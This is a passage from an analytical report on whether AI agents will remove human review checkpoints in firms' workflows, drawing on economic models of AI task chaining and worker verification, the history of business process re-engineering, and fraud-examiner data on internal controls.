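| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides about each step separately, a person does the first two and AI does the last, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in one chain, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives the middle step to AI, although a person would take about half the time that AI and a reviewer need for that step alone.

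The reason is the first step, which AI does well but which takes 25 minutes to review. If a person does the middle step, the chain breaks and somebody has to do or review the first step separately. In such cases, Demirer and colleagues write, "avoiding this checkpoint can dominate". Without the first step, the firm would leave the middle step to a person, because chaining the last two steps takes 14.8 minutes and splitting them takes 10.4.

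They prove a more general version for a step and its two neighbors, holding the rest of the process fixed. No matter how much better a person is than AI at a step, giving the step to AI can still be cheapest, depending on the steps next to it. Once AI has the step, making AI more reliable at that step or its neighbors never moves it back to a person.

With the same numbers, the firm could instead end the chain after the middle step, review the output there, and review the last step separately. This takes 16.7 minutes, so the second checkpoint adds only about one minute. A firm that saw even slight value in checking the intermediate result would keep it. The model includes no such value, so the firm in it chooses the single review.

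The order of the steps also matters. In another of the paper's examples, AI succeeds 70% of the time at two easy steps and 30% of the time at two hard ones. When easy and hard steps alternate, the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. When the two easy steps are next to each other, the firm chains them, and the time falls to about 24 minutes. In the factory, matching, approval and payment follow one another, so they are good candidates for a chain.

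In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham reports that Peyman Shahidi, one of the model's creators, compares lecturers with tutors, whose tasks are similar. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so AI can do several of the steps together. A tutor constantly goes back and forth with a student, which leaves few steps that AI can do together.

Firms may remove checkpoints suddenly because longer chains become worthwhile only once AI passes a certain level of reliability. An earlier version of the paper gives an example with two steps, one short but highly skilled and the other long and simple. Cost is skill multiplied by time, and AI quality is the chance that AI completes a step of standard difficulty.

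| AI quality | Cheapest arrangement | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | A specialist and a less skilled worker each do one step by hand | 18 |
| 25% to 77% | The specialist works by hand; the other worker uses AI | Falls from 18 to about 12.5 |
| Above 77% | AI does both steps, and the less skilled worker reviews the result | Falls from about 12.5 towards 2 |

The skilled step is six times as difficult for AI as the standard one, so at the switching point AI gets it right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). The firm still removes the specialist, because the model assumes that the less skilled worker will recognize every failure. This is a strong assumption, since that worker could not do the step.

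### Hand-offs between people

In the long run, the firm in the model can also change which tasks each job includes. A job with more tasks requires more skills, and the firm pays for all of those skills for every hour the employee works. Splitting the job avoids this but requires a hand-off, which takes time. Demirer and colleagues give an example in which AI makes a hand-off between two workers unnecessary. The last row below changes one of their numbers to show the effect of cheaper coordination.

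| Situation | Cost of one combined job | Cost of two jobs with a hand-off |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, hand-off takes 5 units of time | 36 | 26 |
| AI assists with both tasks, hand-off still takes 5 | 16 | 18 |
| AI assists with both tasks, hand-off takes 3 | 16 | 14 |

Without AI, the firm employs two specialists. Once AI reduces the skill and time that the tasks require, one person can do both jobs, and the hand-off between them disappears. But if AI also makes the hand-off faster, employing two specialists becomes cheaper again. An earlier version of the paper predicted that faster hand-offs would lead to more specialization. The October 2026 version says that AI could make jobs broader or narrower overall.

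In this model, cheaper coordination on its own therefore preserves hand-offs between people. Human checkpoints disappear because firms save on reviews inside an AI chain, and because falling skill requirements let one person cover more tasks. A firm could drop several reviews by using AI chains and still pass work between more people than before.

In the model, though, hand-offs only add costs. If the payables clerk notices something odd in work from the dock, that incidental check has no value in the calculation. The model also has no separation of duties, so the person who reviews an AI output may be the one who requested it, unlike a manager approving someone else's purchase. The model never deletes a step, so an approval in the sequence would remain a step, but AI could perform it in the middle of a chain.

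### Evidence from usage data

Demirer and colleagues compared the model's predictions with data on what people use AI for. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of occupations. To identify which ones people do with AI, they used Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies millions of conversations with its AI model, Claude. O\*NET does not record the order people do their tasks in, so the researchers asked GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. The October 2026 version adds business processes from the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), whose member groups document activities in the order people perform them.

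If firms form chains, tasks done with AI should come in runs. In the O\*NET data, people used AI for 13% of tasks, and the average run was 1.45 tasks long. That was longer than in 1,000 random reorderings of the same tasks, so the clustering is unlikely to be chance. But an average of 1.45 means that at least 55% of the runs contained a single task, and in the model a single AI task always gets a human review.

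The model also predicts that people will use AI for a task more often if they use it for the tasks on either side. To test this, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. People were about 12 percentage points more likely to do a task with AI if they did the task just before it with AI, and the figure was the same for the task just after. The difference fell to 4 or 5 points when they compared only tasks in the same detailed category of activity. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference in that comparison.

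The evidence is weaker for the prediction that scattering AI-suitable tasks through a job reduces the use of AI. An earlier version of the paper found this in O\*NET with a broad definition of which tasks suit AI, but not with a narrow one. In the October 2026 version, the relationship is statistically significant in the APQC processes but not in O\*NET. One possible reason the O\*NET result changed is that the earlier analysis measured scattering with the broad definition but adjusted for the number of suitable tasks with the narrow one. Some of the apparent effect of scattering may have come from the number of suitable tasks.

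The generated task orders are reasonably stable. When the researchers tried ten other prompts, the resulting orders agreed on about 80% of task pairs, and the main results held. But a language model may place similar tasks next to each other, and people who find AI useful for one task will often find it useful for a similar one. This could produce runs of AI use even if nobody was trying to avoid a review. Demirer and colleagues say their results are associations and do not establish causes.

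The bigger problem for a question about checkpoints is that these data do not show whether anyone reviewed the output. The researchers count a task as automated if, in most of the classified conversations about it, people only gave Claude instructions or fed results back to it. By that measure, communicating traffic and crossing rules to students and adults is an automated task. People may have asked Claude to write road-safety leaflets, but we can't tell from the label whether they read the leaflets before handing them out.

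When the researchers looked only at tasks labeled as automation, the link with neighboring tasks was much weaker. It was usually 1 or 2 percentage points in comparisons within the same group of occupations or category of activity, and often statistically insignificant. O\*NET also lists tasks by occupation, so a purchasing agent's list doesn't include the department manager's approval, and the data can't show whether that approval disappeared. The tests support the idea that people use AI for neighboring tasks but provide almost no evidence that firms have removed checkpoints between people.

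### If reviewers miss some errors

In the model, the reviewer catches every failure, so every finished result is correct. The firm minimizes its wage bill, and the model leaves out fraud and harm to customers. Burnham says chains keep their advantage even if the quality of individual steps is slightly lower, but the model can't represent that loss because people repeat the work until it is right.

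The following extension, which is not part of Demirer and colleagues' model, allows the reviewer to approve bad work but keeps the three steps, the 95% success rate and the 10-minute reviews. Suppose a reviewer who checks each step misses 30% of bad outputs, while a reviewer who sees only the final output misses 60%. The difference is plausible because an error can become harder to see later. If AI misreads a delivery note as 200 cartridges instead of 180, someone comparing the two numbers could easily spot the error, but someone looking only at the finished payment of $9,000 would see nothing strange.

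If the success rate is q and the reviewer misses a share m of bad outputs, the chance that an approved output is bad is

(1 − q) × m / (q + (1 − q) × m)

For one step with its own review, this is 0.015 / 0.965, or about 1.6%. Over three steps, the chance of at least one error is about 4.6%. For the chain, q is 0.857 and m is 0.6, so about 9.1% of results are bad. These calculations assume that an error in any step spoils the result, that reviewers never reject good work, and that later reviewers do not catch errors from earlier steps.

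Removing two reviews now saves about 20 minutes and adds about 4.5 bad results per hundred. This is worthwhile only if a bad result costs less than roughly $460, the value of about 7.6 hours of the reviewer's time at $60 an hour. The $5,000 loss in the earlier decision rule is far above this limit, so the factory should keep the separate reviews if these miss rates are right.

| AI success per step | Bad outputs missed at the end | Bad results, three reviews | Bad results, one review | One review pays if a bad result costs less than |
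|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 9.4% | 18.2% | 4 hours |
| 95% | 60% | 4.6% | 9.1% | 7.6 hours |
| 99% | 60% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 37 hours |
| 95% | 30% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 205 hours |

In the last row, the reviewer misses 30% of bad outputs in both arrangements, and the rates of bad results are nearly equal. Each of the three reviewers checks only one step, so each error has only one chance of being caught. Almost all the harm from removing the two reviews comes from errors becoming harder to see in the final output. If later reviewers also caught some earlier mistakes, the separate reviews would have a larger advantage.

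A firm could therefore keep most of the saving by improving the final review. Suppose a 20-minute final review that includes the source documents brings the miss rate back to 30%. The chain would still take about 9 minutes less than it does with three reviews, with almost the same share of bad results. Experiments on how well people review work can help establish which miss rates are realistic.

The paper's example with the 30% middle step depends much more on the reviewer catching errors. That chain fails about three times for every success, so the reviewer sees mostly bad work. If the reviewer missed 10% of the bad work, about 22% of the approved results would be bad. If a person did the first two steps without error and reviewed AI's work on the last, the same 10% miss rate would make about 1% of the approved results bad.

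Even this extension leaves out deterrence. An employee who knows that the firm reviews only the final payment can alter an earlier record so that the payment looks right.

### Whether the reviewer bothers to check

A firm that relies on one final review also needs the reviewer to do it properly. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, the worker decides how much checking to do. The worker can do a task by hand, give it to AI and accept the result, or give it to AI and check. Checking takes effort, and a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. The chance of success after giving the task to AI is

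A + (1 − A) × D × H

where A is AI's success rate, D is the chance that the worker detects an AI error, and H is the worker's own success rate.

The worker and the firm both weigh success against effort, but the firm has more at stake. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative settings, success is worth 14 more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the firm, and the worker's effort lowers the firm's payoff by only 30% as much as it lowers the worker's. AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Suppose the effort of doing the task by hand lowers the worker's payoff by 2.5. The model gives the following results for two workers who differ only in how well they can check AI's work.

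| Worker's choice | Chance of success | Change for the worker | Change for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | – | – |
| Poor checker: uses AI and accepts the result | 65% | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| Good checker: uses AI and checks the result | 80% | +2.0 | +1.7 |

For a worker who would rarely find an error, checking isn't worth the effort, and the effort saved by using AI is worth more to them than the lower chance of success. This choice doesn't come from laziness or overconfidence, so the problem differs from automation bias, and training workers to have accurate beliefs about AI would not solve it. In the model, overestimating AI makes the problem worse but isn't needed to cause it.

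Better AI can also lower the success rate. Suppose another worker can do the task by hand with 1 unit of effort and can't spot AI errors at all. When AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If AI improves to 70%, the worker hands over the task, and the success rate falls to 70%. The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work given to AI, so the best choice is to hand over either all of the work or none. Huang and colleagues find a smoother transition if handing over more work carries a growing penalty, but better AI can still lower the success rate.

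This is a particular concern for AI chains because a single reviewer covers every step. In the extended example above, with 95% success per step, about 14% of results would be bad if the only reviewer approved everything unread. If one of three separate reviewers did the same and the other two still caught 70% of errors, about 8% would be bad.

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. In their example of 38 cases, one clinician correctly identified all 14 possible findings in 17 cases (44.7%) alone and 15 (39.5%) with AI. AI alone did so in 14 (36.8%). Using AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. The model implies that this clinician detected only about 9% of AI's errors. The sample is far too small to support a general conclusion, and the researchers present the example as an illustration of the method,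 not as a test of the model.

The model suggests that firms should reward checking directly if they can observe it. This makes workers more likely to check AI's output and narrows the range of cases in which AI worsens the firm's results, although the size of the effect depends on the worker's ability. Time limits can have the opposite effect by leaving too little time for careful checking. A firm that counts approvals per hour would still have a signature on every payment, but it would encourage reviewers to approve payments without reading them.

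## What happened when earlier technology cut coordination costs

Companies' coordination costs fell substantially in the 1980s and 1990s, when shared databases and office networks let people in different departments see the same records at the same time. Many firms redesigned their work around these systems, a practice consultants called business process re-engineering. Unlike AI agents, the software of the time could not negotiate with a supplier or investigate a complaint, but the period is still the nearest historical test of whether checkpoints disappear when information becomes easy to share.

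### Ford's accounts payable department

The standard example is Ford, which employed more than 500 people in accounts payable in North America in the early 1980s. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes how managers there expected new computers to cut that number by about 20%, until they found that Mazda's department had five people. After adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, they concluded that Ford's department was five times as big as it should be.

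For the three-way match, Ford's clerks compared 14 items of data across the three documents, and spent most of their time on cases where the documents disagreed. Ford asked suppliers to stop sending invoices. A buyer now entered each order in a database. When goods arrived, the dock clerk looked for a matching order, then either accepted and recorded the goods or sent them back. The computer matched three items and prepared the check. Where Ford introduced this process, it cut the staff by 75%.

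| Check | Before | After | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order against receipt | A payables clerk compared paper copies | The computer compares part number, unit of measure and supplier code | Automated, with fewer items |
| Receipt against invoice | A payables clerk compared them | There is no invoice | Vanished |
| Goods that fit no order | A payables clerk investigated afterwards | The dock clerk refuses them | Moved to the dock |
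| Where to send the money | Hammer does not describe the old procedure | The buyer makes sure the order has the right details | Now with purchasing |

The redesign strengthened control in one respect, because the dock clerk could turn goods away before Ford owed anything for them, which payables clerks could never do. It also made the match less likely to fail for trivial reasons. If each item had a 1% chance of disagreeing, a 14-item match would fail for about 13% of deliveries and a three-item match for about 3%. But some of those disagreements would have been real errors, so fewer mismatches do not necessarily mean fewer errors.

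Hammer counted the end of discrepancies between the financial and physical records as a benefit. Part of that benefit is real, because nobody has to copy figures from one form to another. But discrepancies also disappear when one of the records is eliminated. Suppose 200 cartridges arrive and the dock clerk types 220. An invoice for 200 would have exposed the mistake. Without one, the firm may pay for 220 and depend on the supplier to point out the error. At least one Ford supplier kept printing invoices, threw them away, and compared Ford's payments with the amounts it would have billed. That supplier would notice an underpayment, but it had less reason to report an overpayment.

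The invoice was probably a weaker protection against fraud, since anyone who invents a supplier can also print its invoices. After the change, though, the buyer both placed the order and supplied the payment details. The dock clerk's record became the main safeguard against a dishonest buyer, so Ford relied more on keeping purchasing and receiving separate.

The staffing figures show that a firm could remove most of the people from a matching process. Hammer gives no figures for overpayments or fraud before and after the change, so readers can't tell what the firm lost by removing them. The case also reached the public through people with a commercial interest in it. According to the management magazine strategy+business, researchers at the consulting firm Index collected stories of redesigned work, including Ford's, and Index built a new consulting practice on them.

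### Fewer hand-offs and later checks

At Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer, a policy application used to pass through as many as 30 steps, five departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. Hammer reports that most of this time went on passing information between departments. Another insurer estimated that people worked on an application for 17 minutes of the 22 days it spent in the company's offices. In the decision rule from transaction-cost economics, nearly all of the cost was delay (w) rather than reviewers' time (c).

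Mutual Benefit gave each application to one case manager, who had access to shared databases and an expert system (software that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge). The average processing time fell to between two and five days, and each case manager could handle more than twice as many new applications as before. For difficult cases, the case manager could consult a senior underwriter or a doctor, but these specialists, who had once been checkpoints, now only advised.

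Hammer argues that passing work from person to person causes errors, and that it blurs accountability because nobody is responsible for the whole. This is also a fair objection to relying on incidental checks. When 19 people handle an application, each can assume that somebody else checked the difficult part, whereas a single case manager is responsible for all of it. Mutual Benefit may well have gained accountability from the same change that removed 18 chances to spot a problem.

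One manufacturer began checking small purchases after they were made instead of before. Cheap and unimportant items made up about 35% of its orders, and the purchasing process sometimes cost more than the goods. Bezant and Brouwers (2001), in *System Integration Controls*, put the usual estimates for approving a purchase, producing the order and matching the invoice at $50 to $200. The manufacturer let departments buy directly from a list of approved suppliers with a bank credit card, and compared the bank's record with its own accounts at the end of each month. The list still prevented purchases from unknown suppliers. But a department could buy goods it didn't need from an approved supplier, and the monthly comparison might not reveal this, because the bank recorded only what the department spent.

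### What re-engineering did to internal control

In *The impacts of business process re-engineering on organizational controls*, Sia and Neo (1996) examined what happened to controls in 28 published cases and found a shift towards automated control, deferred review, self-management and market mechanisms. Deferring a review turns a preventive control into a detective one, which finds errors only after they occur. Self-management can remove the separation of duties, because the same person does the work and checks it. Companies are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, so these cases probably make the new controls look better than they were on average.

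*Reengineering Effectiveness and the Redesign of Organizational Control* (Sia and Neo, 1997) examines Singapore's tax authority. Again, controls changed more than they disappeared. The authority automated some controls and relied on outside agencies for others. It also varied its controls more finely, put more weight on checks at the end of the process, and judged work more by its results. Sia and Neo found that these controls were hard to put into practice in an organization with a deep-rooted culture of traditional control. They warned that ignoring control in a redesign can expose the organization to too much risk, while a redesign that contradicts managers' beliefs about control can defeat itself.

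Employees still reported intense monitoring after the tax authority removed checkpoints. Sia and Neo (2008), in *Business process reengineering, empowerment and work monitoring*, surveyed 99 employees about their work before and after the change. In routine work, the authority also tightened its rules, which left little room for discretion. Staff gained real freedom only in non-routine work, where monitoring also increased. The survey covered employees' perceptions in a single organization and did not measure how many mistakes the monitoring caught.

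Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, which combine a company's finance, purchasing, stock and other records in one set of software, had a similar effect in a Singapore hospital. *Enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems as a technology of power* (2002) draws on interviews with 23 people and a survey of more than 200 users. The system made staff's work more visible to managers and colleagues but did not give staff significantly more freedom to make decisions. Managers resisted the loss of power that came with the software and worked to regain that power. The hospital had bought the system mainly because its old one could not handle dates after 1999, and it made little attempt to redesign jobs.

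That lack of redesign may explain some of the disagreement in the wider research. *A Contingency Analysis of Post-Bureaucratic Controls in IT-Related Change* (Tang, Soh and colleagues, 2000) lists 16 earlier studies of information technology and control. Four found that employees gained decision-making power, and three found that they lost it. The others that examined the question found no change, mixed effects or no clear answer. Five of the 16 reported closer monitoring, and none reported less. Tang and colleagues suggest that employees gain power when an organization changes its strategy, structure and culture along with its software, and that little changes when it only computerizes its old procedures.

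A log of everyone's entries can partly replace a checkpoint by helping people detect problems, deter misconduct and establish who is responsible. But it only helps detect problems if somebody reads it, and it cannot block a payment.

### Which decisions moved up and which moved down

Case studies can't show how common these changes were. The best statistical evidence concerns the related question of who gets to decide. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes technology that makes it easier to learn enough to make a decision yourself from technology that makes it easier to ask someone else. The first should push decisions down to the people closest to the work, and the second should push them up.

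For example, suppose a plant manager faces the same kind of investment decision ten times a year. Learning to judge it well would cost $2,000 a year, and referring it to headquarters costs $150 each time in explanation and delay, or $1,500 in all. Headquarters should decide. If a better database halves the cost of learning to $1,000, the plant manager should decide. If a company network then cuts each referral to $50, the total falls to $500 and the decision should go back to headquarters. (These figures are illustrative.)

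To test this, the researchers used data on 950 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked plant managers how much they could invest without prior approval from headquarters, and how much say they had over hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The investment question directly measures a checkpoint. The researchers averaged the four answers into an autonomy score and compared it with records of the software and networks each firm used.

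| Technology | What it mainly makes cheaper | Outcome | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | Learning, for managers | Plant manager's autonomy | +0.19 standard deviations |
| Intranet (an internal company network) | Asking | Plant manager's autonomy | −0.19 standard deviations |
| Computer-aided design and manufacturing | Learning, for workers | Workers mostly control both their pace and their tasks | +10 percentage points |
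| Intranet | Asking | Workers mostly control both their pace and their tasks | −4 percentage points, not statistically significant |

The first two estimates are each a little more than twice their standard error, so they are imprecise but unlikely to be due to chance. They are also modest. Raising the share of firms with ERP from about 34% to 54% would increase average autonomy by only 0.04 standard deviations. Bloom and colleagues still consider this substantial because, in their data, it matches the effect of a 38% rise in the share of employees with degrees. The result for design software is less certain because few firms in the sample used it.

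Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP, so Bloom and colleagues predicted ERP use from a firm's distance to Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP supplier, is based. Firms farther away were less likely to have ERP, and distance should not affect how much a firm delegates. For intranets, they used differences in telephone-line prices between countries. The estimated effects kept the same direction and became much larger. However, distance and telephone prices predicted the use of the technologies less well than the researchers would have liked. When they combined the two, only the ERP estimate remained significant, and only at the 10% level. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their size.

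Bloom and colleagues also checked whether easier coordination could explain the results. If plant managers used the new systems to settle matters without going through headquarters, ERP and intranets should both have increased their autonomy, but intranets reduced it. The effects were also no larger in multinationals, firms active in several industries, or plants away from headquarters, where coordination should matter most.

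When it becomes easier to ask headquarters for approval, firms seem to ask more often. A request for approval is itself a message, so easier communication lets firms make more of them. This fits poorly with the simple prediction that easier communication removes checkpoints.

### Why fewer layers do not show fewer controls

American companies became flatter over this period. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) used job descriptions, reporting lines and pay records from more than 300 large US firms. It found that significantly more managers had come to report directly to the chief executive, and that there were fewer levels between the chief executive and division heads.

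Guadalupe and Wulf (2008), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, find that stronger competition led large US firms to remove levels of management and widen the chief executive's span of control between 1986 and 1999. The flattening of these firms may therefore not show that computers made middle managers and their approvals unnecessary. The same firms paid division managers more and tied more of their pay to performance. Performance pay is a form of outcome control, so these firms may have used it to replace some supervision.

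A level of management also differs from a checkpoint. Suppose large orders need signatures from a department manager, a regional manager and the finance office, and the firm abolishes regional managers. It could send those orders to the division head, let software apply a spending limit, or drop the second signature. The organization chart would look the same in all three cases, but the last two would remove a human check. Conversely, Ford got rid of a check and most of the clerks who did it, but a count of the levels between its chief executive and its divisions would not show this.

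Giving managers more direct reports may weaken the checks that remain. A chief executive who spends 20 hours a week with direct reports has four hours for each of five people but only two for each of ten. Each approval could then get half as much attention, even if the number of approvals stayed the same.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In 2002, years after firms began using databases and networks to coordinate more cheaply, the United States required public companies to document their controls more thoroughly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after large accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom cost investors billions of dollars. A 1977 law already required public companies to keep adequate accounting controls, but the new Act made them show that the controls worked. Senior executives had to certify financial reports, managers had to assess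 internal control over financial reporting every year, and outside auditors had to give an opinion on it, at least at larger companies. Companies prepared by recording who approved what, testing whether those approvals had happened, and keeping the evidence.

Re-engineering largely survived the Act, which did not require every firm to have the same approvals or to go back to matching paper invoices. A company could keep an automated match if it could show that the match worked and that only authorized people could change its settings. The Act mainly brought back documentation, testing and named responsibility, while most of the old hand-offs did not return. Software probably helped with the record-keeping too, because a system that sends a manager a request can also record who approved it and when.

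The scandals don't prove that firms had cut too many checkpoints either. At WorldCom, senior finance executives had staff record ordinary running costs as long-term investments, which inflated profits. The executives used their authority over the accounts to override controls, and a few hundred more payables clerks probably wouldn't have stopped them. The Act is better evidence about losses that fall outside the firm, because investors bore much of the cost of weak controls and Congress changed the companies' incentives. A 1995 forecast based only on coordination costs would have missed that change.

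### Agents that also use judgment

In all of these cases, software carried information and applied fixed rules, and people handled what the rules did not cover. Ford's dock clerk decided what to do with a delivery, and Mutual Benefit's case manager could call a doctor. At the tax authority, employees gained freedom in non-routine work, while software and formal rules controlled routine work more tightly. These cases suggest that firms will take people out of routine matching and leave them with the exceptions. But firms may have left the exceptions to people only because no software could handle them. If so, that reason disappears once an agent can write to a supplier about a short delivery and decide whether to accept the answer.

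AI agents also make the distinction between learning and asking less clear, because they make both easier. An agent can give a plant manager the expertise to decide alone, or send headquarters a complete file in seconds, so it could shift decisions to the plant or to headquarters. Headquarters might then use its own agent to answer the requests, in which case more decisions would formally go up for approval but nobody there would have looked at them. Bloom and colleagues' data come from a time when people received the decisions sent to headquarters.

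Monitoring may also work differently with AI agents. The tax officials and hospital staff had careers to protect, so a record of their work gave them a reason to behave. A similar record of an agent's work can help a firm catch the agent's mistakes, and it may deter an employee from giving the agent a dishonest instruction. Studies of tax officials can't show whether it would deter the agent itself.

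Re-engineering was also slow and hard to overlook. Ford had to teach dock clerks to use computer terminals, give buyers new responsibilities and persuade suppliers to stop sending invoices. Hammer wanted the people in charge to ask why each step existed, including whether a manager's signature on a requisition was a control or a decision. An agent can read the same invoices, fill in the same forms and replace the clerk in the existing process, so a firm can install one without asking why each step exists.

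## Audit and fraud data on missing or overridden controls

Before a firm lets AI agents take over its purchasing steps, it would help to know how much error and misconduct those steps prevent. Nobody can observe this directly, but fraud investigators record what went wrong at organizations that lost money, and public companies in the United States must disclose serious weaknesses in their controls.

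### What fraud examiners found in 2,402 cases

The largest collection of cases is in *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Every two years, ACFE surveys investigators about occupational fraud, which means using one's job to enrich oneself at the employer's expense. For this edition, it asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and it received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median time to detection was 12 months.

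The examiners also named the main weakness that had contributed to each fraud.

| Main weakness | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Lack of internal controls | 33% |
| Override of existing controls | 19% |
| Lack of management review | 18% |
| Poor tone at the top | 7% |
| Lack of competent people in oversight roles | 7% |
| Lack of independent checks or audits | 4% |
| Everything else | About 12% |

The pattern is stable. ACFE's *2024 Report to the Nations* (2024) gives 32% for a lack of controls and 19% for override.

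In about half of the cases, examiners blamed a missing or bypassed control. This is weaker evidence for checkpoints than it looks. "Lack of internal controls" could mean that nobody approved payments, that one person held two conflicting roles, or that the storeroom had no lock. Examiners also made this judgment afterwards, when almost any successful fraud can be attributed to a missing control. ACFE did not ask the same question about organizations that suffered no fraud, and many of them may lack the same controls.

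The override figure is a reason not to rely on the number of approvals. Override also isn't confined to senior people, since examiners cited it in 20% of frauds by ordinary employees, 19% of those by managers and 20% of those by owners and executives. An agent that applies a spending limit to everyone may resist an impatient director better than a junior clerk would, but only if the director can't get somebody to change the limit.

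The survey is a better guide to the size of losses (L in the decision rule from transaction-cost economics) than to how often fraud happens. A firm that wants to minimize its expected costs should use the average loss, $1,457,000, rather than the median. The average was 14 times the median because a few cases were enormous. But both figures are probably too high for an ordinary fraud, because each examiner reported only their largest case, and 29% of them had investigated more than 20 frauds in two years.

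Approval limits can miss small, repeated thefts. In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay an invoice that is false, inflated or for personal purchases. These schemes made up 21% of cases and typically cost $90,000 over 14 months, or about $6,400 a month. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a firm with costly delays would require approval only when the possible loss exceeded about $7,300. An employee who stole $6,400 a month from that firm through two or three invoices would never need approval.

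### Management review and software monitoring

ACFE also compared organizations that had each of 18 controls with organizations that did not. The table shows six of them.

| Control | Organizations with it | Median loss, with and without | Difference in loss | Median duration, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 and $186,000 | 55% | 10 and 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 and $150,000 | 53% | 9 and 16 months |
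| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 and $149,000 | 50% | 8 and 16 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 and $200,000 | 50% | 12 and 18 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 27% | $65,000 and $128,000 | 49% | 8 and 12 months |
| Employee support programs | 63% | $80,000 and $125,000 | 36% | 12 and 12 months |

Management review was associated with the largest difference in losses, 55%. ACFE uses the term for managers checking controls, processes, accounts or transactions against company policy. Much of this checking happens after the fact, so the 55% does not estimate how much requiring a signature on a purchase requisition would reduce losses.

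Management review probably doesn't explain the lower losses either. A code of conduct was associated with 50% lower losses, but it seems unlikely to halve theft by itself. Support programs, such as counseling for debt or addiction, were associated with 36% lower losses. They might remove some people's motive to steal, but a simpler explanation is that well-run organizations have counseling, codes of conduct and management review, and also lose less money.

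A crude way to allow for this is to assume that counseling has no effect on fraud and that the whole 36% comes from being well run. Management review would then account for a further reduction of about 29%, and data monitoring for about 27%. These estimates deserve little weight, but they suggest that a large part of the headline differences could disappear in a fairer comparison.

Counting only detected frauds can also create a difference in losses where none exists. Suppose two firms each suffer ten thefts, of $10,000, $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. One firm has management review and discovers all ten, so its median detected loss is $55,000. The other has no review and discovers only the five largest, so its median is $80,000. Review appears to cut the median loss by 31%, although both firms lost the same amount.

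Data monitoring did nearly as well as management review, but ACFE's figures don't show that software can replace reviewers. That would require comparing organizations that had only monitoring with organizations that had only management review, and ACFE doesn't give that comparison. Going by the shares in the table, at least two in five of the organizations with monitoring also had management review, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Management review may therefore account for part of the low losses in the monitoring row.

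Automated monitoring was also rarely how a fraud first came to light. It detected 3% of cases, compared with 13% for management review. Fewer organizations had monitoring, but even among those that did, it detected only roughly 6% of frauds, compared with 18% for management review in organizations that had it. Monitoring may have deterred people, or its alerts may have led managers to investigate frauds that examiners then credited to management review. Monitoring caught frauds relatively quickly, after a median of seven months, compared with 12 for management review.

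Four in five of the defrauded organizations changed their controls afterward. Of those, 77% introduced or modified management review and 66% introduced or modified data monitoring. This is some evidence that firms add software to human review rather than replace it, at least soon after a loss. The survey does not separate simple rules, such as flagging duplicate invoices, from AI that can read a supplier's emails, so today's agents might well detect more than 3%.

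### Employees as witnesses

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE study. Internal audit, the next most common method, exposed 15%. Employees provided 55% of the tips, which means they exposed roughly 24% of all the frauds (0.43 × 0.55), though some tips had more than one source. Employee tips still seem to have exposed more frauds than managers' reviews of accounts and transactions did.

A process designer would have no reason to list these employees as a control, but an incidental check, such as the payables clerk's call to the dock, may lead to a tip. ACFE did not record how many of the people who reported a fraud had handled the transactions involved. Some may have noticed only that a colleague was spending more than their salary could support.

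Examiners reported at least one behavioral warning sign in 84% of cases. The fraudster was living beyond their means in 39%, was unusually close to a supplier or customer in 17%, and was controlling or unwilling to share duties in 12%. Hindsight makes such signs easier to see, and ACFE gives no figures for honest employees, many of whom also live beyond their means. But coworkers can notice signs that an agent with access only to invoices and stock records can't.

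Fraudsters also prepare for checks on documents. They created fake physical documents in 39% of cases and fake electronic ones in 28%. A three-way match can't expose a fraud if the order, receiving report and invoice are all false but consistent, while a dock worker who knows that no truck came that day can expose it.

If fewer employees handle a transaction, fewer can report a problem with it. Suppose eight people handle the factory's purchases and one of them steals. If each of the other seven has a 4% chance of noticing and reporting the theft, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.96⁷, or about 25%. If agents replace everyone but the thief and one colleague, the chance falls to 4%.

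The real drop may be smaller. People in a large group may each leave it to someone else to speak up, in which case the seven colleagues contributed less to detection than the calculation assumes. Employees outside the process can still notice the boat. Customers and suppliers provided about a third of tips, or roughly 14% of cases, and a supplier who is asked for a bribe can still complain after the factory automates its purchasing.

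A process with fewer people also has fewer potential thieves. If all eight employees were equally likely to steal, cutting the number to two would prevent three-quarters of the frauds. But the remaining two would have more access than any of the eight had before and would be less likely to get caught. ACFE's data cannot show which effect is larger, because the survey did not measure how tips vary with the number of people in a process.

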